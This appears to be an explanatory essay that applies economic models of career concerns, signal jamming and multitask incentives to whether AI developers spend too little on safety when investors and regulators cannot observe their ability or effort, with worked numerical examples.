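# Underinvestment in AI safety when outsiders cannot observe a developer's ability or effort

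## What outsiders can and cannot see about an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Before each release, its managers decide how much money, computing power and staff time to spend, and how much delay to accept, to make the model less likely to do harm. Together, these make up the developer's safety effort. Investors, customers, job applicants, voters and regulators have a stake in that decision but see little of it. They see the developer's visible performance, which consists of scores on benchmarks (standardised tests of what a model can do), release dates, revenue and occasional public incidents.

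Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how people behave when others judge them by their results without seeing their talent or effort. Their theories bear on whether AI developers spend too little on safety because outsiders can't see these things, and whether developers lose more or less by being cautious as a result.

A developer might have $100 million to spend in the months before a release. It can spend the money on capability, such as longer training or better data for coding, or on safety, such as testing for dangerous abilities and building safeguards against misuse. Some work can serve both, such as training a model to follow instructions. After the release, outsiders learn how well the model scores and whether anything goes wrong, but not how the developer split the money.

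### What reaches the public

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers divide a training budget between research, safety and product work. The simulated customers cannot assess a model's abilities directly, so they rely on published scores, news coverage and their own experience. Funders use scores, market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents. Regulators use leaderboards, technical reports, audits and incident reports. Only the developer sees its internal test results and user data. The simulation assumes these limits, so its results are not evidence for them.

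The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that developers know what safety problems arose in development and how a model did on internal tests, but do not disclose much of this. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so outsiders cannot judge even a developer's capability fully from its public products.

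*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed many of their criteria in between, and harder criteria may explain some of the fall. Companies usually published evaluations of capabilities and risks. They disclosed least about training data, computing power (including how they allocate it) and what happens after release.

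In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many developers invest substantially in safety, but object that users, insurers, investors and policymakers cannot verify this. Even published test results rarely include the exact test conditions or any way to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

Lapses that no benchmark score would reveal can stay hidden for a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off.

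### Ability, effort and motive

Suppose the example developer's model scores 70 on some benchmark. The score depends on the developer's ability and on how its managers split the budget this time. Ability is a lasting quality of the developer, such as its researchers' skill at turning a given budget into a better model. Outsiders want to know it but cannot see it directly. It interests investors because it will carry over to the next model.

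Suppose a developer's score equals its ability plus one point for every $10 million it spends on capability. A developer of ability 63 that spends $70 million on capability and $30 million on safety scores 70. A developer of ability 61 that spends $90 million on capability and $10 million on safety also scores 70, though it spends only a third as much on safety.

Hidden effort is effort that outsiders cannot observe and so cannot reward directly. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines as an incentive problem that arises when an action is costly and others observe it imperfectly. A hospital might pay extra for a model whose maker spent $30 million on safety. But it cannot tell that model from one whose maker spent $10 million, so it offers both the same price, and the maker that spent less keeps the $20 million it saved.

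Outsiders also cannot see a manager's motives. Some managers care about preventing harm even when it brings in no revenue, and others do not. Knowing that a developer is capable does not help an outsider guess which kind of manager runs it. Economists class hidden motives under adverse selection, their term for hidden information about what someone is like, as distinct from what they do.

### Career concerns, signal jamming and signalling

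Future pay, funding or office often depends on how others judge one's ability. Economists call the incentive to influence that judgment "career concerns", and the standard account of it is Bengt Holmström's model of a manager in a labour market.

Investors in the example know that capability spending raises scores. If they expect the developer to spend $80 million on capability, they subtract eight points from its score and treat the rest as ability, so a score of 70 implies an ability of 62. If a developer of ability 62 then moves another $10 million from capability to safety, it scores 69. Investors cannot see the move, so they estimate its ability at 61. To avoid looking less able than it is, the developer keeps spending $80 million on capability.

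This is signal jamming, in which a developer takes hidden action to improve its visible performance and so raise outsiders' estimate of its ability. Investors expect the action, discount for it and arrive at the right estimate, but the developer still has to keep doing it.

Luck also affects real scores, so sensible investors change their estimate of a developer's ability by less than one point for each point of score. The reputational weight, φ, is the amount they change it per point. If φ is 0.5 and each point of estimated ability is worth $10 million to the developer in its next funding round, moving $10 million to safety loses it $5 million in funding, in addition to any revenue it loses by selling a weaker model.

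*Career concerns incentives* (Koch, Morgenstern and Raab, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made more effort when their ability was hidden. Students acting as managers each had a random ability between 0 and 19, which nobody knew at first, and could buy between 0 and 19 units of effort. Other students, acting as firms, then bid for the managers and earned a manager's ability minus the wage. In one version the firms saw only the sum of ability and effort, and in the other they saw each separately. Theory also predicts more effort when ability is hidden, with up to 12 units in that case and none when firms can see ability. The firms overpaid slightly, but their bids were about right, since they made roughly zero profit on average. The experiment offered only one kind of effort, so it does not show which of two tasks a manager would favour.

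The effect of signal jamming on safety spending depends on how outsiders learn about a developer's ability. It reduces spending when they learn mainly from benchmark scores, but could increase it when they learn mainly from public incidents.

In signalling, by contrast, a developer that already knows its own type (its ability or its motive) makes a visible, costly choice that others would find too expensive to copy. It might hold back a finished model for three months of public testing. The delay is informative only if it costs a careless developer at least as much as that developer would gain by passing for a careful one. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states this condition in general form. If investors would value a careful developer $50 million more, the delay must cost a careless one at least $50 million. It must also cost the careful one less than that, which could happen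 because its model needs fewer repairs when testers find faults.

Signals also need institutions to make them work. *Costly Signalling in DAOs* (2024), which is about organisations run through blockchain software, cites licensing and credentials as older examples. AI developers have fewer such institutions to draw on. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks.

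The two theories differ on who knows the developer's ability at the start. In standard career-concerns models, nobody does. In *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025), for instance, the employer and worker start with the same beliefs about the worker's ability, and both learn from how the project turns out. A developer in that position cannot reveal its ability through a choice, because it has no private knowledge of it. In signalling models, the developer knows its ability from the start, and its choice reveals it. Actual developers are probably somewhere in between, since they have seen their unreleased models but cannot be sure that their methods will produce the next advance.

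### Private and social underinvestment

A developer can put too little effort into safety by two standards. Private underinvestment is less safety effort than the developer would choose if outsiders could see its ability and effort. Social underinvestment is less safety effort than would be best after accounting for harm to everyone.

Suppose the example developer loses $10 million in later revenue for every $10 million it moves from capability to safety. The first five $10 million moves reduce its expected losses from incidents by $25 million, $18 million, $12 million, $7 million and $4 million, respectively. If outsiders could see everything, the developer would make three moves and spend $30 million on safety, because a fourth would cost $10 million and save only $7 million.

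Suppose incidents also hurt people who are neither customers nor owners, and the same five moves save those people $20 million, $15 million, $10 million, $6 million and $3 million. The fourth move is now worth $13 million to everyone together, so the best level of safety spending is $40 million. The developer still stops at $30 million, which is social underinvestment without private underinvestment.

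Suppose now that outsiders cannot see the split. Each $10 million moved from capability to safety then also costs the developer the $5 million in funding worked out above, so a move has to save it more than $15 million. The developer stops after two moves, at $20 million. It would have chosen $30 million if outsiders could see the split, so it underinvests privately. Whether it also underinvests socially depends on who else has a stake. Suppose incidents hurt no third party, but every $10 million taken out of capability deprives users of $6 million of benefit that the developer could never have charged for. When users' losses are counted too, a move must save more than $16 million, and the best level is the $20 million the developer already spends, so it does not underinvest socially.

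| Case | Actual safety spending | Developer's choice in full view | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see everything; incidents hurt third parties | $30m | $30m | $40m |
| Outsiders see only results; users lose from a weaker model | $20m | $30m | $20m |
| Outsiders see only results; incidents hurt third parties | $20m | $30m | $40m |

Private underinvestment is the only kind caused entirely by the information problem. In the bottom row, full visibility would raise safety spending from $20 million to $30 million. Spending would still be $10 million short because the developer would not pay for harm to others. That shortfall matters because many of the harms that Bengio and colleagues review fall on third parties.

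### From a manager to a company or a politician

Holmström wrote about one manager's wage, but economists have since applied his reasoning to firms, finance and politics, as Koch and colleagues note. For an AI developer, the counterparts of the wage are its valuation, the terms on which it can raise money and the quality of the people willing to work there. A researcher choosing between two job offers is in effect estimating each company's ability.

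The analogy between a manager and an AI company is imperfect in several ways. A manager keeps their own talent, but a company can lose its talent when a dozen researchers leave. Funders also value existing customers and revenue, so estimated ability is only part of what they reward. A company is also made up of people with different interests, so a chief executive whose own standing depends on this year's AI model may cut safety work that shareholders would want to keep if they could see it. The assumption that developers and outsiders are equally ignorant of a developer's ability is also harder to defend, because developers know things about their unreleased systems that outsiders don't.

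For a politician, the outsiders are voters, the ability they judge is competence, and the reward is re-election. Safety effort might be funding a regulator that tests AI models, and visible performance might be economic growth or the absence of a disaster. But re-election is all or nothing, while a company's valuation changes gradually. A slight loss of reputation can therefore end a career in a close race but make no difference in a safe seat. Voters also choose partly by party, and one voter among millions has little reason to study how well a government prepares for rare events.

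### Four answers

No published model appears to apply career concerns directly to AI safety spending, so applying them to AI developers is partly an argument by analogy. The closest papers do not include an audience that rewards developers for the ability it thinks they have. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows that a company supplying a model to other firms may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of its investment, but ability plays no part in that result. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models investment in performance and safety under legal minimum standards. *Information Hazards in AI Races* comes closer by comparing races in which rivals know each other's capabilities with races in which they do not, but it deals with what rivals know about each other rather than what an audience believes about them.

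Economists and political scientists offer four answers to the question of whether hidden ability and effort reduce safety spending. The first is that concern for reputation makes developers work harder at everything, including safety, because good results today raise what others will pay them later. The second is that developers cut the safety work outsiders cannot see in order to look more capable. The third is that they spend too much on the safety work outsiders can see, to prove that they are able or careful. The fourth is that competition, and harm that developers cause others but do not pay for, matter more than anything outsiders fail to observe. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors have a model of this fourth kind. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model implies that developers may themselves favour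 industry-wide rules, because common limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

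## The case that reputation makes developers work harder

The idea that concern for reputation makes people work harder, even when nobody can see them working, goes back to research on why large companies function. Shareholders spread their money over many firms to reduce risk, so few have much reason to watch the managers of any one. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the job market disciplines managers instead. Employers judge a manager's talent by past successes and failures and set later pay accordingly, so slacking reduces a manager's future earnings.

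Fama gave three conditions under which reputation fully removes a manager's incentive to slack. The manager's talent must be uncertain and keep changing, so that employers have to infer it from results. Employers must draw sensible conclusions from those results. The later changes in pay must be large enough to outweigh what the manager gains by slacking. Fama conceded that the last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gave examples to give it substance.

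In one of them, a manager's talent drifts at random from year to year, and luck also affects results. Employers pay each year what they expect the manager to produce, and interest rates are zero. If employers give half the weight to the latest year's result when forming that expectation, a manager whose slacking costs the firm $100 earns $50 less the next year, $25 less the year after, then $12.50, and so on. The cuts add up to $100, so the manager gains nothing by slacking.

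Fama did not think this always happens. A manager close to retirement will leave before most of the pay cuts come, and luck makes the cuts come more slowly. The effect can also be too strong. For example, a young economist may gain far more in reputation from a good article than the article is worth to its publisher.

### Effort in a two-period model

Fama had no explicit model of how a manager chooses effort. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper he wrote in 1982, built one to find out when Fama was right. The version with two periods, which Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through, is the easiest to follow. What the manager produces in the first period is

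output = ability + effort + noise

where noise is luck. Nobody knows the manager's ability, not even the manager, but everyone knows its average, m, and its variance, which measures how widely ability differs between managers. The manager chooses an effort level, a, at a personal cost g(a). Employers see only the output. In the second period they pay the manager whatever they then believe the manager's ability to be.

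Employers subtract the effort they expect, a*, from the output. Their new estimate is a weighted average of m and the remainder:

estimate = (1 − φ) × m + φ × (output − a*)

φ = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

This φ, the reputational weight, is close to 1 when managers differ greatly and luck matters little, and close to 0 when luck matters far more than anything else.

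From the manager's side, output will on average be m + a, so the estimate will on average be m + φ(a − a*). One more unit of effort raises second-period pay by φ. If a dollar next period is worth β dollars now (β is the discount factor), that gain is worth βφ today. The manager adds effort until the cost of a little more, written g'(a), equals the gain:

g'(a) = βφ

Suppose g(a) = a²/2, so that g'(a) = a, and β is 1. When ability and noise both have a variance of 1, φ is 1/2 and effort is 0.5. If the variance of ability rises to 4 and the variance of noise stays at 1, φ rises to 4/5 and effort rises to 0.8, so more uncertainty about ability leads to more effort. The efficient level is 1, because each unit of effort adds one unit of output and the marginal disutility of effort, g'(a), is below one until effort reaches 1.

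This is signal jamming, so employers are not fooled, but the manager would still lose by slacking. Say average ability is 10, both variances are 1 and employers expect effort of 0.5. If the manager supplies that effort, employers estimate the manager's ability at 10 on average. If the manager does nothing, output is 10 on average. Employers subtract the expected 0.5 to get 9.5, then estimate ability at 9.75, halfway between 9.5 and the average ability of 10. Doing nothing saves the manager an effort cost of 0.125 but loses 0.25 in pay.

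Everyone couldn't settle on no effort either. If employers expected none, a manager who supplied 0.5 would raise the estimate to 10.25, gaining 0.25 at a cost of 0.125, and employers would soon learn to expect that effort. Holmström compares the manager's position to a rat race, but the effort still adds 0.5 to output. He contrasts this with students who work hard for grades in subjects that will never make them more productive.

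### Effort over a longer career

With more periods, effort depends on whether ability changes. If ability is fixed, employers learn more about it each year and give less weight to the latest result, so working hard does less to change their minds. With both variances still at 1, β at 0.9 and a career that goes on indefinitely, effort is about 1.56 in the first year, well above the efficient level, because a good start raises pay in every later year. Effort falls to 0.53 by the tenth year and about 0.15 by the fiftieth.

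To keep the incentive alive, Holmström lets ability drift, as Fama had. Each year a random shock makes the manager somewhat more or less able, so there is always something new to learn. Write r for the variance of these shocks divided by the variance of noise. In the long run employers keep a share μ of their old estimate each year and give the remaining 1 − μ to the latest result, where

μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r + r²/4)

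An extra unit of output raises pay by 1 − μ next year, by μ(1 − μ) the year after, by μ²(1 − μ) the year after that, and so on. Discounting these gains and adding them up gives the condition for long-run effort:

g'(a) = β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ)

With r = 1, μ is about 0.38, so the extra unit raises pay by 0.62, then 0.24, then 0.09 in successive periods. At β = 0.9, effort is about 0.85. With r = 0.1, μ is about 0.73 and the gains arrive more slowly (0.27, 0.20, 0.14), so effort falls to about 0.71 at the same β.

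| Variance of ability shocks relative to noise (r) | Share of old estimate kept (μ) | Effort at β = 1 | Effort at β = 0.9 | Effort at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

The β = 1 column is Fama's case, in which a manager values future pay as much as present pay. This manager works at the efficient level however noisy the results are, because the gains always add up to one. A less patient manager's long-run effort falls below that level, and noise widens the gap by delaying the reward. Holmström concluded that Fama's result holds only under quite restrictive conditions. When his paper appeared in a journal in 1999, he added a note that its opening paragraph on Fama no longer reflected his thinking.

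*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) also corrects mathematical errors in Holmström's paper. Holmström's formula for fixed ability counts a pay rise in the same year as the effort, although the firm has already paid that year's wage. In the example above, it would give first-year effort of 2.56 instead of 1.56. His general formula for drifting ability has an extra factor of μ. In the long run, it would give effort of 0.32 for r = 1 and 0.52 for r = 0.1, reversing the finding that effort is greater when ability changes more. The long-run formula given above is correct, but it does not follow from his general formula.

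Heinsalu adds that effort fades to nothing only if the manager dislikes every bit of it, since people will always do the part of a job that they don't mind. Also, at β = 1 a manager's lifetime payoff is infinite, so there is no best level of effort without a convention for choosing one. This is the case in which Fama is right, but Heinsalu finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

### What the model implies for safety

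The model applies to safety if outsiders can see how safe a developer's AI systems are. Output is then the developer's safety record, ability is its skill at preventing harm, and noise is luck. A developer that neglects safety has more failures than outsiders expect, so they conclude that it is less skilled than they thought, and it loses customers, funding and recruits.

On this view, uncertainty about developers' ability makes them work harder. Developers are young companies whose staff and methods change quickly, so outsiders know little about them at first and have to keep learning. In the model, this gives developers strong incentives to work hard at the start and fairly strong ones later. The laboratory experiment by Koch and colleagues, in which people worked harder when their ability was hidden, fits this prediction.

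However, the effect on effort depends on what outsiders learn. Two exercises in Liang's notes show this for the two-period model with both variances equal to 1. If employers also see a test of the manager's ability that is as noisy as output, they rely less on output, and effort falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If they instead get equally noisy information about the manager's luck, they rely more on output, and effort rises to 2/3. By the same reasoning, an independent rating of a developer's safety skill could weaken its incentive to work on safety, whereas an investigation that showed whether an incident was bad luck would strengthen it.

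Even in this favourable case, a developer with β below 1 eventually puts less effort into safety than it would if outsiders could see that effort and pay for it directly. In the table, the shortfall is 15% for r = 1 and β = 0.9. The case for optimism is that this private underinvestment would remain mild.

### Rare and delayed harm

Outsiders can learn from a developer's safety record only if incidents are frequent enough to create one, as everyday failures are. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper describes these counts as severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. Customers also learn from using a product themselves. Trout (2025) finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure already adds to the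 legal incentive for care when accidents are small or involve a company's own product.

Outsiders can learn very little, however, from a record free of severe accidents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, noted in December 2025 that the frontier AI industry had not yet had a major accident. For example, a skilled developer might have a 0.5% chance of a severe accident each year and an unskilled one a 2% chance. If outsiders initially think a developer is equally likely to be either, ten years without a severe accident should raise their estimate of the chance that it is skilled from 50% to only 54%.

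The reward for preventing such an accident is correspondingly small. Suppose the market values a developer known to be skilled at $1 billion more than one known to be unskilled, and an accident would cut the estimated chance that this developer is skilled from about 50% to 20%. The accident would then cost the developer about $300 million. If dropping some safety work adds half a percentage point to this year's risk, the expected loss of reputation is about $1.5 million. A developer weighing only its reputation against the cost of the work would drop it if it cost more than $1.5 million.

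Outsiders must also be able to trace harm to the developer responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved told investors in their securities filings. The filings covered about half of the incidents that the researchers could match, and mentioned failures of AI systems far more often than harm to society. The results suggest that disclosure catches up with incidents only where someone can hold a company to account. This is evidence about what companies report, not about whether investors mark them down for incidents. The paper leaves the link to share prices for later research.

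Stock returns so far provide little evidence on whether investors punish careless developers. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether shares that are more exposed to news about AI risk earn different returns. Only exposure to news classed as misinformation had a reliable effect, and the peaks in that news came mainly from policy events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. The articles did not yield a usable measure of news about AI system safety. Shen also tests for risks that affect many companies at once, so investors could punish a single careless developer severely without the effect showing up in the results.

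When a severe accident happens, outsiders may blame the whole industry. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which American plant operators realised that they were "hostages of each other". Because a careless developer would pass much of the damage from an accident on to its rivals, including careful ones, Trout expects developers to take far too little care.

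Nuclear operators responded by setting up an institute to inspect plants, share good practice and put pressure on laggards, and Trout considers it unusually effective. So a shared reputation can make companies work harder. But the operators created the institute only after the accident, and it was backed by a regulator that could revoke licences.

Delay weakens the incentive further. In the two-period model with φ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, effort is 0.45 when results arrive after one year. If they take ten years, the reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each year and effort is 0.17. If the manager also has a 20% chance each year of leaving the industry for good, effort is about 0.02. Rapid change in developers' ability strengthens the incentive when results are prompt, but not when they are this late. By the time harm from an old AI model comes to light, outsiders have already learned most of what they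 want to know about the developer's present skill from newer results.

The efficient result also depends on output being the sum of ability and effort. Holmström shows that if output is instead ability multiplied by effort, managers work too hard when employers think they are able and not hard enough when employers think they are less able. If safety works this way, the developers with the worst reputations for safety will be the ones that neglect it.

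*Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* analyses a further problem that can arise when outcomes are simply success or failure. In Holmström's model, the reward for effort is φ whatever employers expect, but expectations matter when effort changes how much an outcome reveals about ability. Suppose that without safety effort, any developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a serious failure for a year. Effort raises this to 98% for a skilled developer but only to 82% for an unskilled one. Outsiders again think each type equally likely.

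If outsiders expect effort, a failure lowers their estimate of the chance that the developer is skilled to 10%, and a year without failure raises it to 54%. With $1 billion again at stake, effort is worth about $44 million to the developer in reputation. If outsiders expect no effort, they attribute every failure to bad luck, so effort does nothing for the developer's reputation. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, provided that effort costs less than $44 million and brings the developer no other benefit. Developers may therefore neglect safety because outsiders expect them to.

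Holmström's manager also has only one task, so working harder to impress employers cannot take effort away from anything else. When a developer has to divide a budget between capability and safety, trying harder to impress outsiders with one can take resources away from the other.

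## The case that hidden safety work is cut to look capable

If outsiders can see how capable a developer's models are but not how safe, concern for reputation can lead the developer to move money from safety to capability. A hypothetical example, not taken from any published model, makes the size of the shift easy to calculate.

### A budget with two uses

A developer has a budget of 1 and spends s on safety and 1 − s on capability. Each unit of capability spending brings in 0.5 in revenue and raises the model's benchmark score by one unit. The score also depends on the developer's ability and on luck. Outsiders see the score but not how the developer divides its budget. For each extra unit of score, they raise their estimate of the developer's ability by φ, the reputational weight. Each unit of estimated ability is worth 1 to the developer in later funding, so capability spending returns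 0.5 + φ per unit.

Safety spending is worth 0.4 × ln(s). This is a negative number that rises to zero as s approaches 1, and it stands for the losses from incidents that the developer still suffers. Spending a little more on safety is worth 0.4/s per unit, so the earliest safety work is worth the most. The developer moves money into safety until a little more would be worth the same in either use:

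0.4/s = 0.5 + φ, so s = 0.4/(0.5 + φ)

| What outsiders know about ability | φ | Safety spending (s) | Revenue minus incident losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know it exactly | 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Ability varies as much as luck | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Ability varies four times as much as luck | 0.8 | 0.31 | −0.13 |

Safety spending halves when outsiders have to infer ability from the score, and it falls further as they become less certain about ability. In Holmström's one-task model, by contrast, the same rise in φ brought effort closer to the efficient level. The 0.80 itself has no significance, because it follows from made-up numbers.

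This is signal jamming, so the developer gains nothing from the shift, but it would lose by unilaterally going back to spending 0.8 on safety. When φ is 0.5, going back would raise its revenue net of incident losses by 0.08 but leave its score 0.4 lower than outsiders expect. They would then cut their estimate of its ability by 0.2, which would cost it 0.2 in funding.

A promise to spend 0.8 on safety would not help either. If outsiders believed it, the developer could spend only 0.4 and gain 0.2 in funding at a cost of 0.08. Outsiders know this, so they would not believe the promise. The shortfall from 0.8 is private underinvestment, and outsiders would only need to see how the developer splits its spending between safety and capability to remove it. They could then subtract the capability spending, so the developer could no longer look more able by spending more on capability.

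### Managers who borrow from the future

Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) describes the same trap for managers who care about their company's current share price. Each year's earnings depend partly on a lasting component that drifts over time and partly on luck, and neither managers nor investors can observe the two separately. Managers can also raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by giving clients less attention or skipping an investment that would pay off later. Investors see total earnings but not how much managers have shifted from future years.

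Suppose managers sell a fraction π of their shares each year and the interest rate is i. When earnings are a dollar higher than expected, investors raise their forecast for every later year by w dollars, which adds w/i dollars to the company's value. Managers gain from this on the shares they sell, and they bear next year's loss only on the shares they keep. They go on borrowing until the last dollar gained this year costs the company this much next year:

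(1 + i)/(1 − π) × (1 + πw/i)

At an interest rate of 10%, managers who sell no shares stop when the last dollar costs $1.10, which is best for the company. If they sell a tenth of their shares and w is 0.5, they stop at $1.83. They therefore turn down a hidden investment that returns 50%, although any return above 10% is worthwhile.

The weight w equals 1 − μ in Holmström's long-run model, so it is larger when the lasting component changes quickly. Quick change makes managers work harder in Holmström's model, but in Stein's model it makes them sacrifice more of the future. With the other numbers unchanged, the return that managers in Stein's model demand from a hidden investment rises from 55% when w is 0.27 to 98% when w is 0.62.

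Stein was answering the economist Michael Jensen, who argued that managers don't behave this way if they care about share prices, because investors can't be systematically fooled. Stein agrees that investors expect the borrowing and allow for it. But if investors assumed there was no borrowing, managers would have a reason to start, so honest earnings cannot last. Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replies that managers who demand a return of 83% will announce only excellent projects, so investors can't tell from the price rise what good projects were rejected. By the same reasoning, a developer whose valuation rises when it announces a safety programme may still be turning down other worthwhile safety work.

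The argument applies only to spending that investors cannot see. Stein excludes new factories, for instance, and a data centre would be just as visible. Extra weeks of testing by a developer's staff are much harder to observe. Companies often report research and development as its own item, but a single total does not show how much went to safety and how much to capability.

Stein expects start-ups to feel less of this pressure because their current earnings reveal little about their future, but he warns against assuming the same of mature companies. A money manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups don't worry about earnings until the companies make a profit. Even so, a young AI developer that is still losing money can face the same pressure over its benchmark scores if investors judge it by them and treat them as a good guide to its next model.

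In *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, Bebchuk and Stole (1994) reach a similar result for long-term projects in general. Managers know more about these projects than investors, and care about the share price in both the short and the long run. When investors cannot observe how much a company invests in such projects, it invests too little. A manager who cuts a hidden project can improve current results without investors lowering their estimate of the project's eventual returns. Safety research whose benefits come years later fits this description well.

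### Pay and tasks that nobody can measure

The same problem can arise inside a company, even when nobody is trying to learn about anyone's ability. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker put in more effort, but also draws effort away from the other tasks. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

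One of their examples is a building contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor is willing to put in a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care, so under a fixed fee the owner can ask for a sensible balance. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to spend all those hours on speed. If a careless renovation is worthless to the owner, the best contract has no bonus.

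When tasks compete less completely, some bonus may be worthwhile. If the employer can measure one task accurately and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

value of measured work − (unmeasured work lost × value of unmeasured work)

where the work lost is the amount that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of either kind is worth $1 to the employer, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. The best bonus is then 50 cents. If unmeasured work is worth $2 per unit, it is zero. If the tasks help each other, so that each extra unit of measured work adds half a unit of the other kind, the best bonus is $1.50 when both are worth $1.

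A developer's board could apply this by paying researchers fixed salaries instead of bonuses for benchmark scores. But nobody sets the developer's own reward for a high score. That reward arises because investors use the score to estimate the developer's ability, and an investor who ignored this information would make worse investments.

The board could instead pay managers extra for safety. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, analyse a similar case, in which a hospital can pay doctors for the number of patients they treat, while the quality of treatment affects their reputation with other hospitals. The more reputation rewards one task, the more the employer must pay for the other to keep the same balance between them. At an AI developer, reputation rewards capability, so the extra pay would have to be for safety, which requires a measure of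 safety good enough to write into a contract. Such pay would also correct only for managers' personal ambitions. A board that itself wants a higher valuation would have little reason to offer it.

In *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, Caruana and Celentani (2002) find that results-based pay may not fully remove the effects of reputation, even when firms can design it freely. In their model, managers learn on the job whether they are good at predicting which projects will succeed. Early in their careers, managers with the best reputations invest efficiently, those with middling reputations invest too little, and those with poor reputations invest too much. A binding long-term contract could prevent this, but either the firm or the manager may want to break it after the first results come in.

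Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could do this by setting up a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on the model's performance. The team would then have no reason to neglect safety in favour of capability, but the executives who set its budget would still benefit from higher scores.

A case in Stein's paper suggests that it also matters whose reported earnings include the cost. In 1980 the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms. These firms' continuing losses did not appear in Analog's own earnings until 1985, when a change in accounting rules made Analog include them. Its yearly investment in the firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, although its own research spending kept growing. This is one company, and Stein calls the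 case only suggestive.

### Reputation when there are several tasks

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, extend Holmström's model to several tasks and several measures of performance. The agent privately chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the reward is again outsiders' estimate of a talent that nobody knows at the start. The incentive to put effort into a task is

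covariance of talent and (f_a/f)

where f is the probability of the results that outsiders see, and f_a is how much that probability changes with a little more effort on the task. Effort therefore pays when it makes the results typical of talented people more likely. If effort on a task doesn't change what outsiders see, f_a is zero and the task earns no reputation at all. Completely hidden safety work falls into this category.

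Effort can even damage a reputation. In one example, a worker operates a machine and enjoys working up to a level of 1. Outsiders can't see the worker's output, but they can see the machine's condition, which is better when the worker is talented and worse when the worker uses it more. The worker holds back so that outsiders will attribute the machine's good condition to talent. If the worker's cost of effort is (1 − effort)² and φ is 0.5, the worker's effort is 0.75, compared with 1 if outsiders couldn't see the machine's condition.

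Safety work is in a similar position when it takes money away from improving a benchmark score. In the budget example, safety spending falls from 0.80 to 0.40 because outsiders can see a score. More accurate benchmarks reduce it further. If the variance of luck in the score falls from 1 to 0.25 while the variance of ability stays at 1, φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and safety spending falls from 0.40 to 0.31. In *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions*, Nikolova (2004) studies a model with two tasks and also finds that more precise information can distort effort and leave the employer worse off.

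The companion paper, *The economics of career concerns, part II*, applies the theory to government agencies. Officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders are unsure which missions it is pursuing. Weaker incentives are a drawback if officials would otherwise do too little work, but they might be an advantage for the developer in the budget example. If outsiders couldn't tell whether a low score reflected low ability or a large safety budget, they would give the score less weight, and the developer would lose less by spending on safety. But Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, warns that giving an agency additional social goals may make it less accountable.

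### When uncertainty about ability weakens the pressure

In the budget example, greater uncertainty about ability always reduces safety spending. This result depends on funding rising steadily with estimated ability, and it can reverse when the reward is all or nothing.

Bebchuk and Levit (2019), in *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?*, add unknown ability to Stein's model. Shareholders see a profit that depends on the manager's ability, luck and any hidden action that raises current profit at the expense of the future. They then decide whether to replace the manager, who wants to stay. Raising profit slightly helps only a manager who is close to the threshold for being replaced.

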